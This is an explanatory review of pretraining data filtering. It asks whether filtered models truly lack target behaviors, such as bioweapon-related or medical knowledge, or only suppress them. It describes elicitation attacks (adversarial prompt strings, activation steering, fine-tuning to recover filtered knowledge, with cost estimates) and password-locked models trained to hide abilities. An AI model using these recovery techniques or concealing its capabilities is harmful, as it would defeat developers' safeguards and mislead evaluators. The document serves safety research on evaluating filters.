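# Telling absent from suppressed behaviors in models trained on filtered data

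## What filtering does and what it means for a behavior to be absent

Data filtering removes chosen documents, passages or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from a training set before training. Developers filter to keep the model from learning a target behavior, which may be a habit such as abusiveness, a skill such as writing malware, or a body of knowledge such as how to culture a pathogen. If the finished model never shows the behavior, it may lack what the behavior needs, or the capability may be latent, meaning that the model has everything it needs but doesn't produce the behavior unless someone works to elicit it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability "may be indistinguishable from an absent one" to anyone who compares only what models do.

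### From raw text to a filtered model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They collect text from across the internet and clean it, deleting duplicates and often filtering it. In pretraining, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, developers adapt the base model to a particular use. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and they apply reinforcement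 learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalizes outputs they don't.

The crudest filter removes every document that contains a word on a forbidden list. It is fast, but a list that includes "pathogen" removes hospital hygiene leaflets along with weapons manuals. Many filters therefore use a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely a document is to belong to the target domain, the subject matter the filter should remove. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

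In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a word list and a classifier to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model compile the word list from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, roughly 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a classifier, which identified harmless documents to keep. For the strictest version of the filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

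A filter can remove harmless documents (false positives) or let through documents from the target domain (false negatives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, which harm the model's performance on the retained domain, the subject matter on which it should stay as good as before. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to minimize false negatives.

It is hard to know in advance how much of the targeted text a filter will miss. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No labeled documents existed, so they had a language model write some. The classifier that did best on those documents failed on real pretraining text. A two-step filter that included it slightly raised the trained model's score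 on dangerous questions.

Even small leaks can make filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. To filter a medical token, they either left it in the text but didn't train the model to predict it, or replaced it with a blank placeholder. When they flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also cite GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its developers trained it on English documents containing occasional scraps of French, which was enough for them to get basic French out of it.

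### How filtering differs from refusal training and unlearning

Most safeguards come later, once the model has already learned the thing. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, so that it declines. Unlearning goes further and tries to take the knowledge out after the fact. One common method trains the network until target-domain text produces scrambled internal activity, while holding its activity on other text as it was. (The internal activity, or activations, are the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes a text.)

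Rathi and Radford object that both leave the capability in the base model, where an attacker can recover it with a clever prompt or some fine-tuning. After refusal training, it is fairly clear why the behavior is gone, since the model learned the material and then learned not to use it. The reason is less clear for a filtered model. It may never have been trained on the material, or it may have been trained on enough of it to learn the behavior, through text the filter missed, quotations, or harmless text that covers the same topics. O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filtered models do lack the knowledge.

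### Absent and suppressed

The default rate of a behavior is how often the model shows it in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to bring it out. Elicitation is a deliberate attempt to make the model show the most it can do, by prompting it, training it or changing its activations. A behavior with a default rate of zero could be absent or suppressed, so the definitions of those terms have to depend on what it takes to elicit the behavior.

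A behavior is suppressed if the trained network already contains what the behavior requires, so an intervention that supplies little information brings it out. It is absent if the network lacks what it requires, so any intervention that produces the behavior must supply the missing content.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give "supplying information" an exact meaning. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $T$ for a task and $\delta$ for a level of performance on it. They then look for the shortest computer program $P$ that reaches that level when it has the model to work with:

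$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program has to contain any prompt, training examples or altered weights it uses, so its length counts all of them on one scale, in bits. A small value means that little information has to come from outside the model. But a short program can do some simple tasks without any model, and for those tasks a small value is not evidence about the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information that a model contains about a task as the length of the shortest program without the model minus the length of the shortest program with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every experiment gives only an upper bound on its length. A successful elicitation with a short program shows that few bits are enough, but an elicitation that fails or needs a long program doesn't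 rule out that somebody will find a shorter one.

An everyday case may help. Take a model that has never written an insult in a million ordinary conversations.

(a) A user types "Write a cutting remark about my cooking," and the model writes a fresh and rather good one. The request is about 40 characters long and contains no insult. The vocabulary, the idea of what would sting and the turn of phrase all came from the network. Insults were suppressed. (Had the user pasted in a page of insults and asked for one of them back, the request would have supplied the behavior, however short the conversation looked.)

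(b) The request alone fails, but the model produces insults after seeing ten sample exchanges with insulting replies, perhaps 500 words or 3 kilobytes of text. If it now insults new targets in words that the samples did not contain, most of the ability was already there and the samples mainly selected it. If it only repeats the samples, they taught it ten insults and did not reveal an existing ability. Donoway and colleagues explain how so little text can have such a large effect. If a learner is choosing among 1,024 possible rules and an example fits only one of them, that example settles the choice and removes ten bits of uncertainty.

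(c) The model produces no insults in ten samples or in a hundred. Insults appear only after the user fine-tunes it on 5,000 abusive texts, about 9 megabytes, and they improve gradually as the number of texts grows. It is more likely that the behavior was absent and the training supplied the content, though we can't rule out that the user missed a shorter route to it.

There is no natural cut-off between 40 characters and 9 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for a principled one, found none and declined to choose one. Their measurements also show that a capability can be largely present in a model and still require a long program to reach. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, but getting the best performance from a model straight from pretraining typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut the length needed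 for the same performance by several orders of magnitude.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports the same gradual pattern for changes to the weights. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it, and a smooth S-shaped curve fits the whole range. The ends of the scale are still far apart. *Bits That Count*, which measures how many bits of usable information a model absorbs in fine-tuning, reports that drawing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes only a single example. The words "absent" and "suppressed" are safe to use near the ends. In the middle, it is better to report how much it took to draw out the behavior, and to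 allow for behavior that is partly absent. For example, a model may be able to write scornfully but lack the slurs.

For filtered models, the usual way to report the amount is the recovery cost, which is the data, computation or money needed to make a filtered model match its unfiltered twin on the target behavior. The twin is a model of the same design and size, trained the same way on the unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford measure recovery cost as the fine-tuning needed to match the twin. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training data will be a bigger bottleneck for attackers than computation, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for the datasets and tests their experiments drew on. Recovery cost doesn't directly measure how much information is missing, because an attacker with poor methods may use a lot of data and computation to recover something that one good prompt would have brought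 out.

### Four kinds of test

Prompting changes only the input text and leaves the network unchanged. The evaluator may ask directly, assign the model a role, put worked examples before the question, or search automatically for unusual strings of characters that bypass the model's usual behavior.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on samples of the target behavior, or sometimes on unrelated text. The evaluator records how much training it takes for the behavior to appear and how well the model learns to perform it.

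Probing examines a model's internals without changing them. An evaluator trains a small predictor, called a probe, to read some property from the model's activations, such as whether the text it is processing is hostile. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Understanding AI from the Inside* keeping probes as simple as possible, since a powerful probe may compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations.

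Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The evaluator adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ at some layer, and the network continues from $h + \alpha v$. A common way to get $v$ is to average the activations over texts that show the behavior and subtract the average over texts that don't.

### What to compare a filtered model with

A result from any of these tests means little unless it is compared with that of an unfiltered twin. Chen and colleagues gave their filtered model four-option questions about dangerous weapons, and it scored 30.8 percent, where guessing scores 25. The unfiltered twin scored only 33.7 percent. It hardly knew the subject either, so most of the filtered model's ignorance had nothing to do with filtering. Rathi and Radford had the same problem with their smaller models, whose unfiltered versions did too badly on medical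 exams to show whether the filter had worked. For a fair comparison, both models must also get the same amount of training. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw equally many examples, and O'Brien and colleagues trained on some of the filtered text twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

The twin isolates the effect of the filter, but it cannot show whether a test can detect a hidden behavior. To check that, an evaluator needs a model known to hide the behavior. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by fine-tuning them to conceal certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator then tries to elicit the abilities without the password, and a method that fails should not be trusted to establish absence in other models. Hofstätter,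 Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained more models of this kind to compare elicitation techniques. Password-locked models are an imperfect substitute for filtered ones, because late fine-tuning hid abilities that the networks had already learned in full. If a filtered model holds only scattered pieces of a behavior, that behavior might be harder to elicit than any password-locked ability.

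The control at the other extreme is a model that could not have learned the behavior. It guards against the opposite error, which is attributing to the filtered model a behavior that the test itself taught. If ten examples produce insults in this control too, then ten examples are enough to teach insults of that quality, and the same result in the filtered model no longer points to suppression. Vergara-Browne and colleagues included networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. These networks certainly had not learned the behavior, but they also had no English, which makes them very different from the filtered model. A better control would be a fluent model that has certainly never seen an insult, but building one would again require filtering the training data, and the filter could miss some insults (false negatives).

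### Knowledge, skill and disposition

"Behavior" covers knowledge, skills and dispositions, which need separate treatment. Knowledge is holding particular facts, such as which words are slurs. Skill is being able to do something with them, such as writing a hurtful remark. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as being abusive to users who ask for ordinary help. The model in case (a) showed skill when it insulted the cooking, but it did so on request, which is poor evidence of an abusive disposition. The default rate is part of what the evaluator wants to know about a disposition, but it hardly matters for knowledge, because a model may know a fact that nobody happened to ask about.

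Filters do not match these categories exactly. Rathi and Radford note that they wanted to remove text that improves medical capability, but their classifier selects text related to medical knowledge, which may not be the same text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity.

The difference is especially important when a filter removes data by author. A developer might find the most abusive users of a large forum, delete every post they wrote, train a model on the remaining data and announce that the model lacks their behavior. But that data still includes other users quoting the abuse and replying in kind, moderators' rules describing it exactly, and novels about bullies. The developer's claim is about what the model can do and is inclined to do, so it has to be supported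 by tests on the model, not by facts about who wrote the training data.

Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage it, in the hope of making models both less capable of such behavior and less inclined to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that curating pretraining data has large effects on both capabilities and propensities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), however, lists as open questions how well filtering works across different kinds of harm and whether unsafe capabilities can arise from data that a filter has approved. Whether filtering leaves a behavior absent or only suppressed matters a great deal once a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. Someone who wants an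 abusive model has to collect abusive text and pay to train on it if the behavior is absent, but may need only a one-line prompt if it is suppressed.

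## The case that filtered models never learned the behavior

A language model learns about the world from its training text, and much of what it learns can't be deduced from general principles. For example, it has to read somewhere which drug treats a particular parasite. If every document that states this fact is missing from the training set, training never moves the weights toward it, and no prompt can uncover it. A developer who relies on refusal training has to worry about every way around the refusal, but an attacker who gets a filtered model to cooperate fully gains very little. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help anyone make one even if it never refuses.

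If this view is right, a filtered model should react to attacks differently from a model that merely suppresses what it knows. Neither prompts nor direct manipulation of its activations should elicit the behavior. Fine-tuning on unrelated text should not elicit it either, because that text supplies none of the missing content. Fine-tuning on the removed material should produce the behavior, but slowly, at the rate a model learns a new subject. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that a model's robustness to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks the neural circuitry for a behavior. Their own experiment, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, is the most thorough attempt to collect such evidence.

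### Scores before any attack

They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and worked questions. On documents with known labels, their list of 6,178 terms caught 98 percent of those in the target domain, but in a test set that included web pages, only 44 percent of the documents it caught were in that domain. For both main filtered models, they filtered the web text with the word list alone. In the final phase, they removed everything the list caught for the strict version, or 9.36 percent of documents. For the looser version, they passed those documents to the classifier and removed 4.96 percent. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

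The test of what the models knew was WMDP-Bio, a public exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. It was given in two formats. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions and excludes those that other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion version, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25 percent in either format.

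| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Looser filter in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the completion questions, the filtered models scored about at chance, and they lost little or no general knowledge. On multiple choice, they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong options.

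Low scores could also reflect unfamiliarity with the test format, because the filter may have removed biology quizzes along with biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the loosely filtered one on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, all of which had passed the word list. Both models improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

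Chen and colleagues, who ran their experiment at Anthropic and published it in August 2025, found a smaller effect. They describe the fall from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on their weapons questions as a 33 percent reduction. They get that figure by counting only the part of each score that lies above chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The absolute fall is 2.9 points, with an uncertainty of 0.4 on each score. Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or general science at the filtering threshold they chose. The same formula applied to the scores in the table gives reductions of 42 percent (strict) and 50 percent (looser) on multiple choice, and 105 percent (strict) and 84 percent (looser) on completion. The strict completion figure exceeds 100 because that model scored slightly below chance. The Anthropic filter therefore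 removed a smaller share of a smaller body of knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not attack their model, and they leave fine-tuning and prompting attacks to future work. Their result is evidence that filtering lowers scores in a commercial laboratory's training setup, but it cannot show whether the missing third was absent or suppressed.

### How filtered models stood up to attack

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models and ran the same attacks on a model with a safeguard added after training. They chose circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be the hardest such safeguard to remove. In circuit breaking, the developer trains a finished model a little further so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to those it produced before, while activations on harmless text stay the same. In a stronger variant, the developer also disturbs the model's activations during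 this training to provoke harmful output, and trains against that output.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, with lower scores on multiple choice and slightly higher ones on completion. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions before each new one, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than the circuit-broken models. Filtering was the better defense on average against attacks using automatically generated strings of characters. So with prompting alone, it was hard to distinguish a model that had learned the material from one that supposedly hadn't.

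Attacks on the activations gave mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance of the network's internal activity that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the exam. On completion questions, the filtered models resisted the attack better than the circuit-broken ones. On multiple choice, the attack was "surprisingly effective" against filtered models, and the stronger variant of circuit breaking resisted it better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general, since an attack that released real knowledge should have worked in both formats. That is plausible, but they offer it as speculation, and the multiple-choice result is the only one in which filtering was not the best defense against tampering.

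Fine-tuning separated the two kinds of model much more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues first trained them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their scores, but the filtered models did not improve at all. This is the paper's best result for telling absent from suppressed behavior, because WikiText contains practically none of the target content, so any biology knowledge the models recovered must already have been in the weights.

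Circuit breaking is a small, late change to a network that already knows the subject, and almost any further training seems to undo it. A filtered model has no such change. The WikiText result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that filtered models hold intact knowledge behind a thin barrier (the "wrapper" that some researchers believe ordinary fine-tuning adds). It is weaker evidence against the idea that they hold scattered fragments of knowledge from documents the filter missed, because there is no reason to expect training on Wikipedia articles to connect those fragments.

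O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of expert-selected papers in the target domain, over 10,000 steps. The exam questions came from the same body of papers, so the models were training on material close to the answers. The longest earlier attack they list ran for 3,000 steps, and most safeguards had failed within a few hundred. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the attack. The filtered models, which had started between 8 and 12 points behind the unfiltered model, also improved but were still "noticeably worse" than it at the end.

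More recent work confirms that later safeguards hold up poorly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known unlearning methods on the same kind of biological knowledge. Attackers fine-tuned each model on the material it was supposed to have lost, and once they had tried enough settings, no method prevented the model from relearning it.

### Whether $100 of fine-tuning restored the knowledge

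A later paper describes the outcome of the 10,000-step attack quite differently. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write that recovering the performance removed by filtering takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. A reader could easily take this as a correction, because several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also employed some of the people who worked on the original experiment.

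Maiwald and colleagues explain their $50 figure in a footnote. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end chips for four fine-tuning runs, so Maiwald and colleagues put a single full run at close to 10 chip-hours and multiply by $5 an hour. The result is the price of carrying out the attack. It would be the price of recovery only if the filtered models had caught up with the unfiltered one by step 10,000, when the attackers stopped, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they had not. The data support the original reading that the filtered models improved but remained behind.

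This is only limited reassurance, because O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They claim tamper resistance rather than robustness, because they don't expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The experiment doesn't show how much more training would have closed the gap. If twice as much were enough, the computing would still cost about $100, and the model would be protected by the difficulty of collecting the papers. Maiwald and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

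In their own experiment, the filtered models did recover. They used protein language models, which predict missing pieces of a protein's sequence much as an ordinary language model predicts words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, trained models of up to 3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on the removed proteins. Performance on viral proteins returned to, or very close to, the level of a matching model trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning the largest model cost at most about $80 in computing time.

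This doesn't show that the knowledge had been there all along, because the fine-tuning data was the content that had been filtered out. Some of their other results fit the view that the knowledge was absent. When they removed only some families of virus, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so the models had evidently not worked out one family from the others. They also fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and a gap remained between the two throughout. The permitted data had replaced only part of what the filter took away.

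### Filtering single tokens

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, which discards harmless text and still misses some of the text it targets. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18 percent of their training set as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Only 23 percent of all documents had no medical tokens, so filtering by document lets through many passing mentions. These mentions are the obvious weak point in the view that filtered models lack the knowledge because they never read it, and filtering single tokens is the obvious remedy.

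They tested this on models with 521 million weights, removing between 3 and 50 percent of the training tokens. They judged the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a higher loss on medical articles means less medical ability. For any given loss on medical articles, the models with token filtering had a lower loss on biology, the neighboring subject they wanted to keep. Token filtering could thus remove as much medical ability with less damage to biology.

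They then trained a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a developer spends an amount of computation $C_f$ on a filtered model, and that it ends with loss $L_f$ on medical articles. Unfiltered models of different sizes show how the loss falls as computation grows. On logarithmic axes the relation is close to a straight line:

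$$L_b \propto C_b^{-\alpha}$$

Rathi and Radford use that line to find $C_b$, the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the loss $L_f$. The slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. For their largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the version of token filtering that replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown also grew with size, because larger filtered models still get better at medicine, but they improve more slowly than unfiltered ones.

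The figure of 7,000 is easy to misread. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. The matching unfiltered model therefore seems to be smaller than any in the main series, in which case the figure depends on extending the trend line past the measured points. The figure also compares two ways of training from scratch, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who already has the finished filtered model.

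Rathi and Radford point out another weakness of loss as a measure. One version of token filtering switches off training on medical tokens, so a high loss on those tokens is almost guaranteed. The researchers therefore trained their largest models to handle the question format and then tested them on medical questions. The filtered models scored near chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

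The researchers also asked the models questions that people commonly search for online, and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering reduced the correctness of answers by a factor of ten or more. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also said food, but named the wrong germs. One of the token-filtered models attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, filtered models took "cold" to mean low temperature. Some could produce medical words that appeared in a prompt, but they almost never used them correctly. One would expect these answers from a fluent model that had never learned medicine. A model that had learned medicine and then learned to withhold it would be more likely to decline or change the subject, although a developer could presumably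 train one to give nonsense answers.

When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40 percent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. The model evidently kept much of the medical knowledge it had learned early, as we would expect if filtering works by preventing learning and does little to remove what a model has already learned.

### How fast a filtered model catches up

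Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered twin. For comparison, they included a model treated with an unlearning method that scrambles its internal activity on medical text. Among their largest models, the unlearned one needed the fewest tokens to catch up. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, the model with training switched off on medical tokens 3 times as many, and the model with placeholders 13 times as many.

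How the loss fell during fine-tuning is perhaps better evidence than how long recovery took. At the start, the unlearned model's loss on medical articles was three times that of the model with placeholders, so it appeared to know far less medicine. Most of that loss disappeared within a couple of steps of fine-tuning. A few batches of text can't teach medicine, so the knowledge must already have been in the network. The filtered models' loss fell gradually, as it would if they were learning the subject for the first time.

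Document filtering's advantage, though, is only a factor of 1.5, far below the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering over circuit breaking. The two ratios aren't directly comparable because the experiments differ in model size, safeguard and test. But "ten times more robust than unlearning" isn't a general property of filtering, since the figure depends on the best method in one experiment and on the particular attack in the other.

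Filtered models can catch up with unfiltered ones after very little fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1 billion weights. The largest document-filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart's loss on medical articles after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, and the largest token-filtered model did so after about 230,000. A hundred thousand tokens is the length of a novel, and about 0.0005% of the text that the model had trained on.

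A novel's worth of text undid the filter here, while 305 million tokens did not undo it for O'Brien and colleagues, probably mainly because the results rest on different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning how they are written, and much of their content is ordinary English, statistics and biology, which the filter left in. That helps less on an exam about specialized facts. A novel's worth of text cannot hold much of medicine, so either the filtered model already had most of what it needed to predict such articles, or a model can match the loss without having the same knowledge. Either way, loss is poor evidence of how many facts a filtered model lacks.

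In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi took one training step in the reverse direction after every 50 ordinary steps, using some of the removed medical documents to make the model worse at predicting them. At the largest size, this model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times the 100,000 needed with document filtering alone. This counts against the argument from resistance, because the model that was slowest to recover had processed medical documents throughout its training, while the model trained with filtering alone had not. How long a model resists fine-tuning depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what they lack, so a long recovery does not prove that the model never encountered the material.

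### Limits that the authors concede

These experiments all used models much weaker than the ones people worry about. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model got half of the original exam right, and did not turn any of their models into chat assistants. Their exam tests facts, and they concede that real misuse may require other abilities. Exam scores can also depend on things other than knowledge. In a side experiment, they trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false, expecting this to make recovery harder. Scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models better at guessing. If so, some of the improvement from other kinds of fine-tuning may not reflect knowledge either.

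Filtering has worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful placed in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar on a small scale, where their filtered models could answer many questions when given the relevant passage.

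O'Brien and colleagues' most important concession is that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior. A model can reach at least the score their best attack produced, and a better attack might raise it. They tuned their attacks as well as they could but still think others would likely extract more. When attacks fail, the case for absence is stronger if the attacks were numerous and varied, but it always depends on the attackers' skill.

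## The case that filtered behaviors remain within reach

Researchers can study what a model has learned by attacking the finished model or by examining what the filter left in its training set. People who doubt that filtering keeps a model from learning a behavior usually start with the training set. A filter removes text that looks like the target domain, but a model learns from any text that helps it make predictions. It may learn a behavior from material that no classifier would flag, or assemble it from parts that are individually harmless. Doubters point to target text that the filter misses, fragments inside permitted documents, hints that let a model infer what no document states, and data that carry a trait without any visible sign of it.

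### Text that the filter misses

Even a good filter can leave a lot of text behind. Suppose that a developer collects 500 billion tokens, that 0.1 percent of them belong to the target domain, and that the filter catches 95 percent of those. The amount left is

$$500\times10^{9}\times 0.001\times(1-0.95)=25\times10^{6}\ \text{tokens},$$

or about 250 novels. If the filter catches 98 percent, 10 million tokens remain. For comparison, Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to bring a filtered model level with its unfiltered twin at predicting such articles. A model that has trained on 250 times as much target text, the argument goes, can hardly be ignorant of the subject.

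The comparison leaves out dilution. Fine-tuning uses only target text, whereas the 25 million leftover tokens are one in 20,000 of the training tokens. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that dilution had a large effect when they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 70 million weights memorized almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25 percent or less of its training text, and improved steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, it still memorized almost none after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

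Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity and does best to spend it where it reduces the loss most. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the training text and $M$ the model's capacity, and suppose that the part of the loss on web text that capacity can reduce falls as $A M^{-\alpha}$. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the total loss by about $(1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. Spent on biographies, it lowers the loss by $rk$, where $k$ is larger if each fact makes up more of the biographical text. The biographies are worth storing only if

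$$rk > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}.$$

The value of $k$ depends on how many different facts the leftover text covers. If it repeats a few facts, $k$ is high and the model may learn them. Gu and colleagues got models to memorize more biographies by discarding some so that the rest appeared more often. Their 70-million-weight model began to learn when each biography took up roughly one token in a million. At that rate, such a model could learn roughly 50 biographies from the 25 million leftover tokens, far fewer than one might expect from text as long as 250 novels. This is a long extrapolation, though, because their main tests used shares of 10 to 45 percent, thousands of times higher than what a filter leaves.

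The right-hand side of the inequality shrinks as $M$ grows, so a larger model can learn from a smaller share. When Gu and colleagues kept the mixture fixed and enlarged the model, it went from memorizing very few biographies to memorizing most of them within a narrow range of sizes. They warn that small models may therefore reveal little or nothing about what larger ones will learn from a small body of text. This is the best argument for taking seriously the text that filters miss. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had 6.9 billion weights, and a much larger model trained on the same filtered data might learn what theirs did not.

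Text that the filter misses probably also does more harm when every piece teaches the same thing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They let varying amounts of Spanish past the filter, and the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few stories got through. Every Spanish story uses the same grammar and many of the same words, whereas knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help with the next person's. The evidence is mixed on whether missed text teaches skills more easily than facts, because Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they tested whether models learned to calculate the slope of a line.

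### Fragments inside permitted documents

Some target text gets through the filter because it sits inside a document that the developer wants to keep. Radford, Wu and colleagues report an example in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. They collected about 8 million web pages, 40 gigabytes of text, and deliberately removed the pages that were not in English. They then tested GPT-2 on translation by showing it pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new sentence to translate. It did better than they expected, so they ran a language detector over the training text and found 10 megabytes of French. Some of it was in English articles that quoted a French phrase and gave its meaning.

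The ten megabytes of French that got past the filter made up 0.025 percent of GPT-2's training text, and were about 500 times less French than translation researchers commonly used at the time. GPT-2 could still translate, but poorly. The usual measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how far its wording overlaps with a human translator's. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, helped by its command of English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 was no use as a French translator, but the filter had plainly not kept French out, so this is a good example of a partly absent behavior.

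The 25 million tokens in the earlier calculation would come to roughly 100 megabytes, ten times as much as the French text in GPT-2's training data, though in a training set about 50 times as large. Later models took in far more foreign text by accident, so an ability that seems to come from nowhere may come from data that nobody had counted. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens used to train Google's PaLM and found more than 30 million translation pairs covering 44 languages. About 1.4 percent of the natural-language training examples were bilingual.

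GPT-2 was not compared with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so its scores don't show how much effect the filter had. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for a related case in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish), with 60 billion tokens of each. For the filtered versions, they removed every document they identified as containing both languages, about 2 percent of the total. Filtering lowered the average translation score (BLEU) from 22.3 to 9.8.

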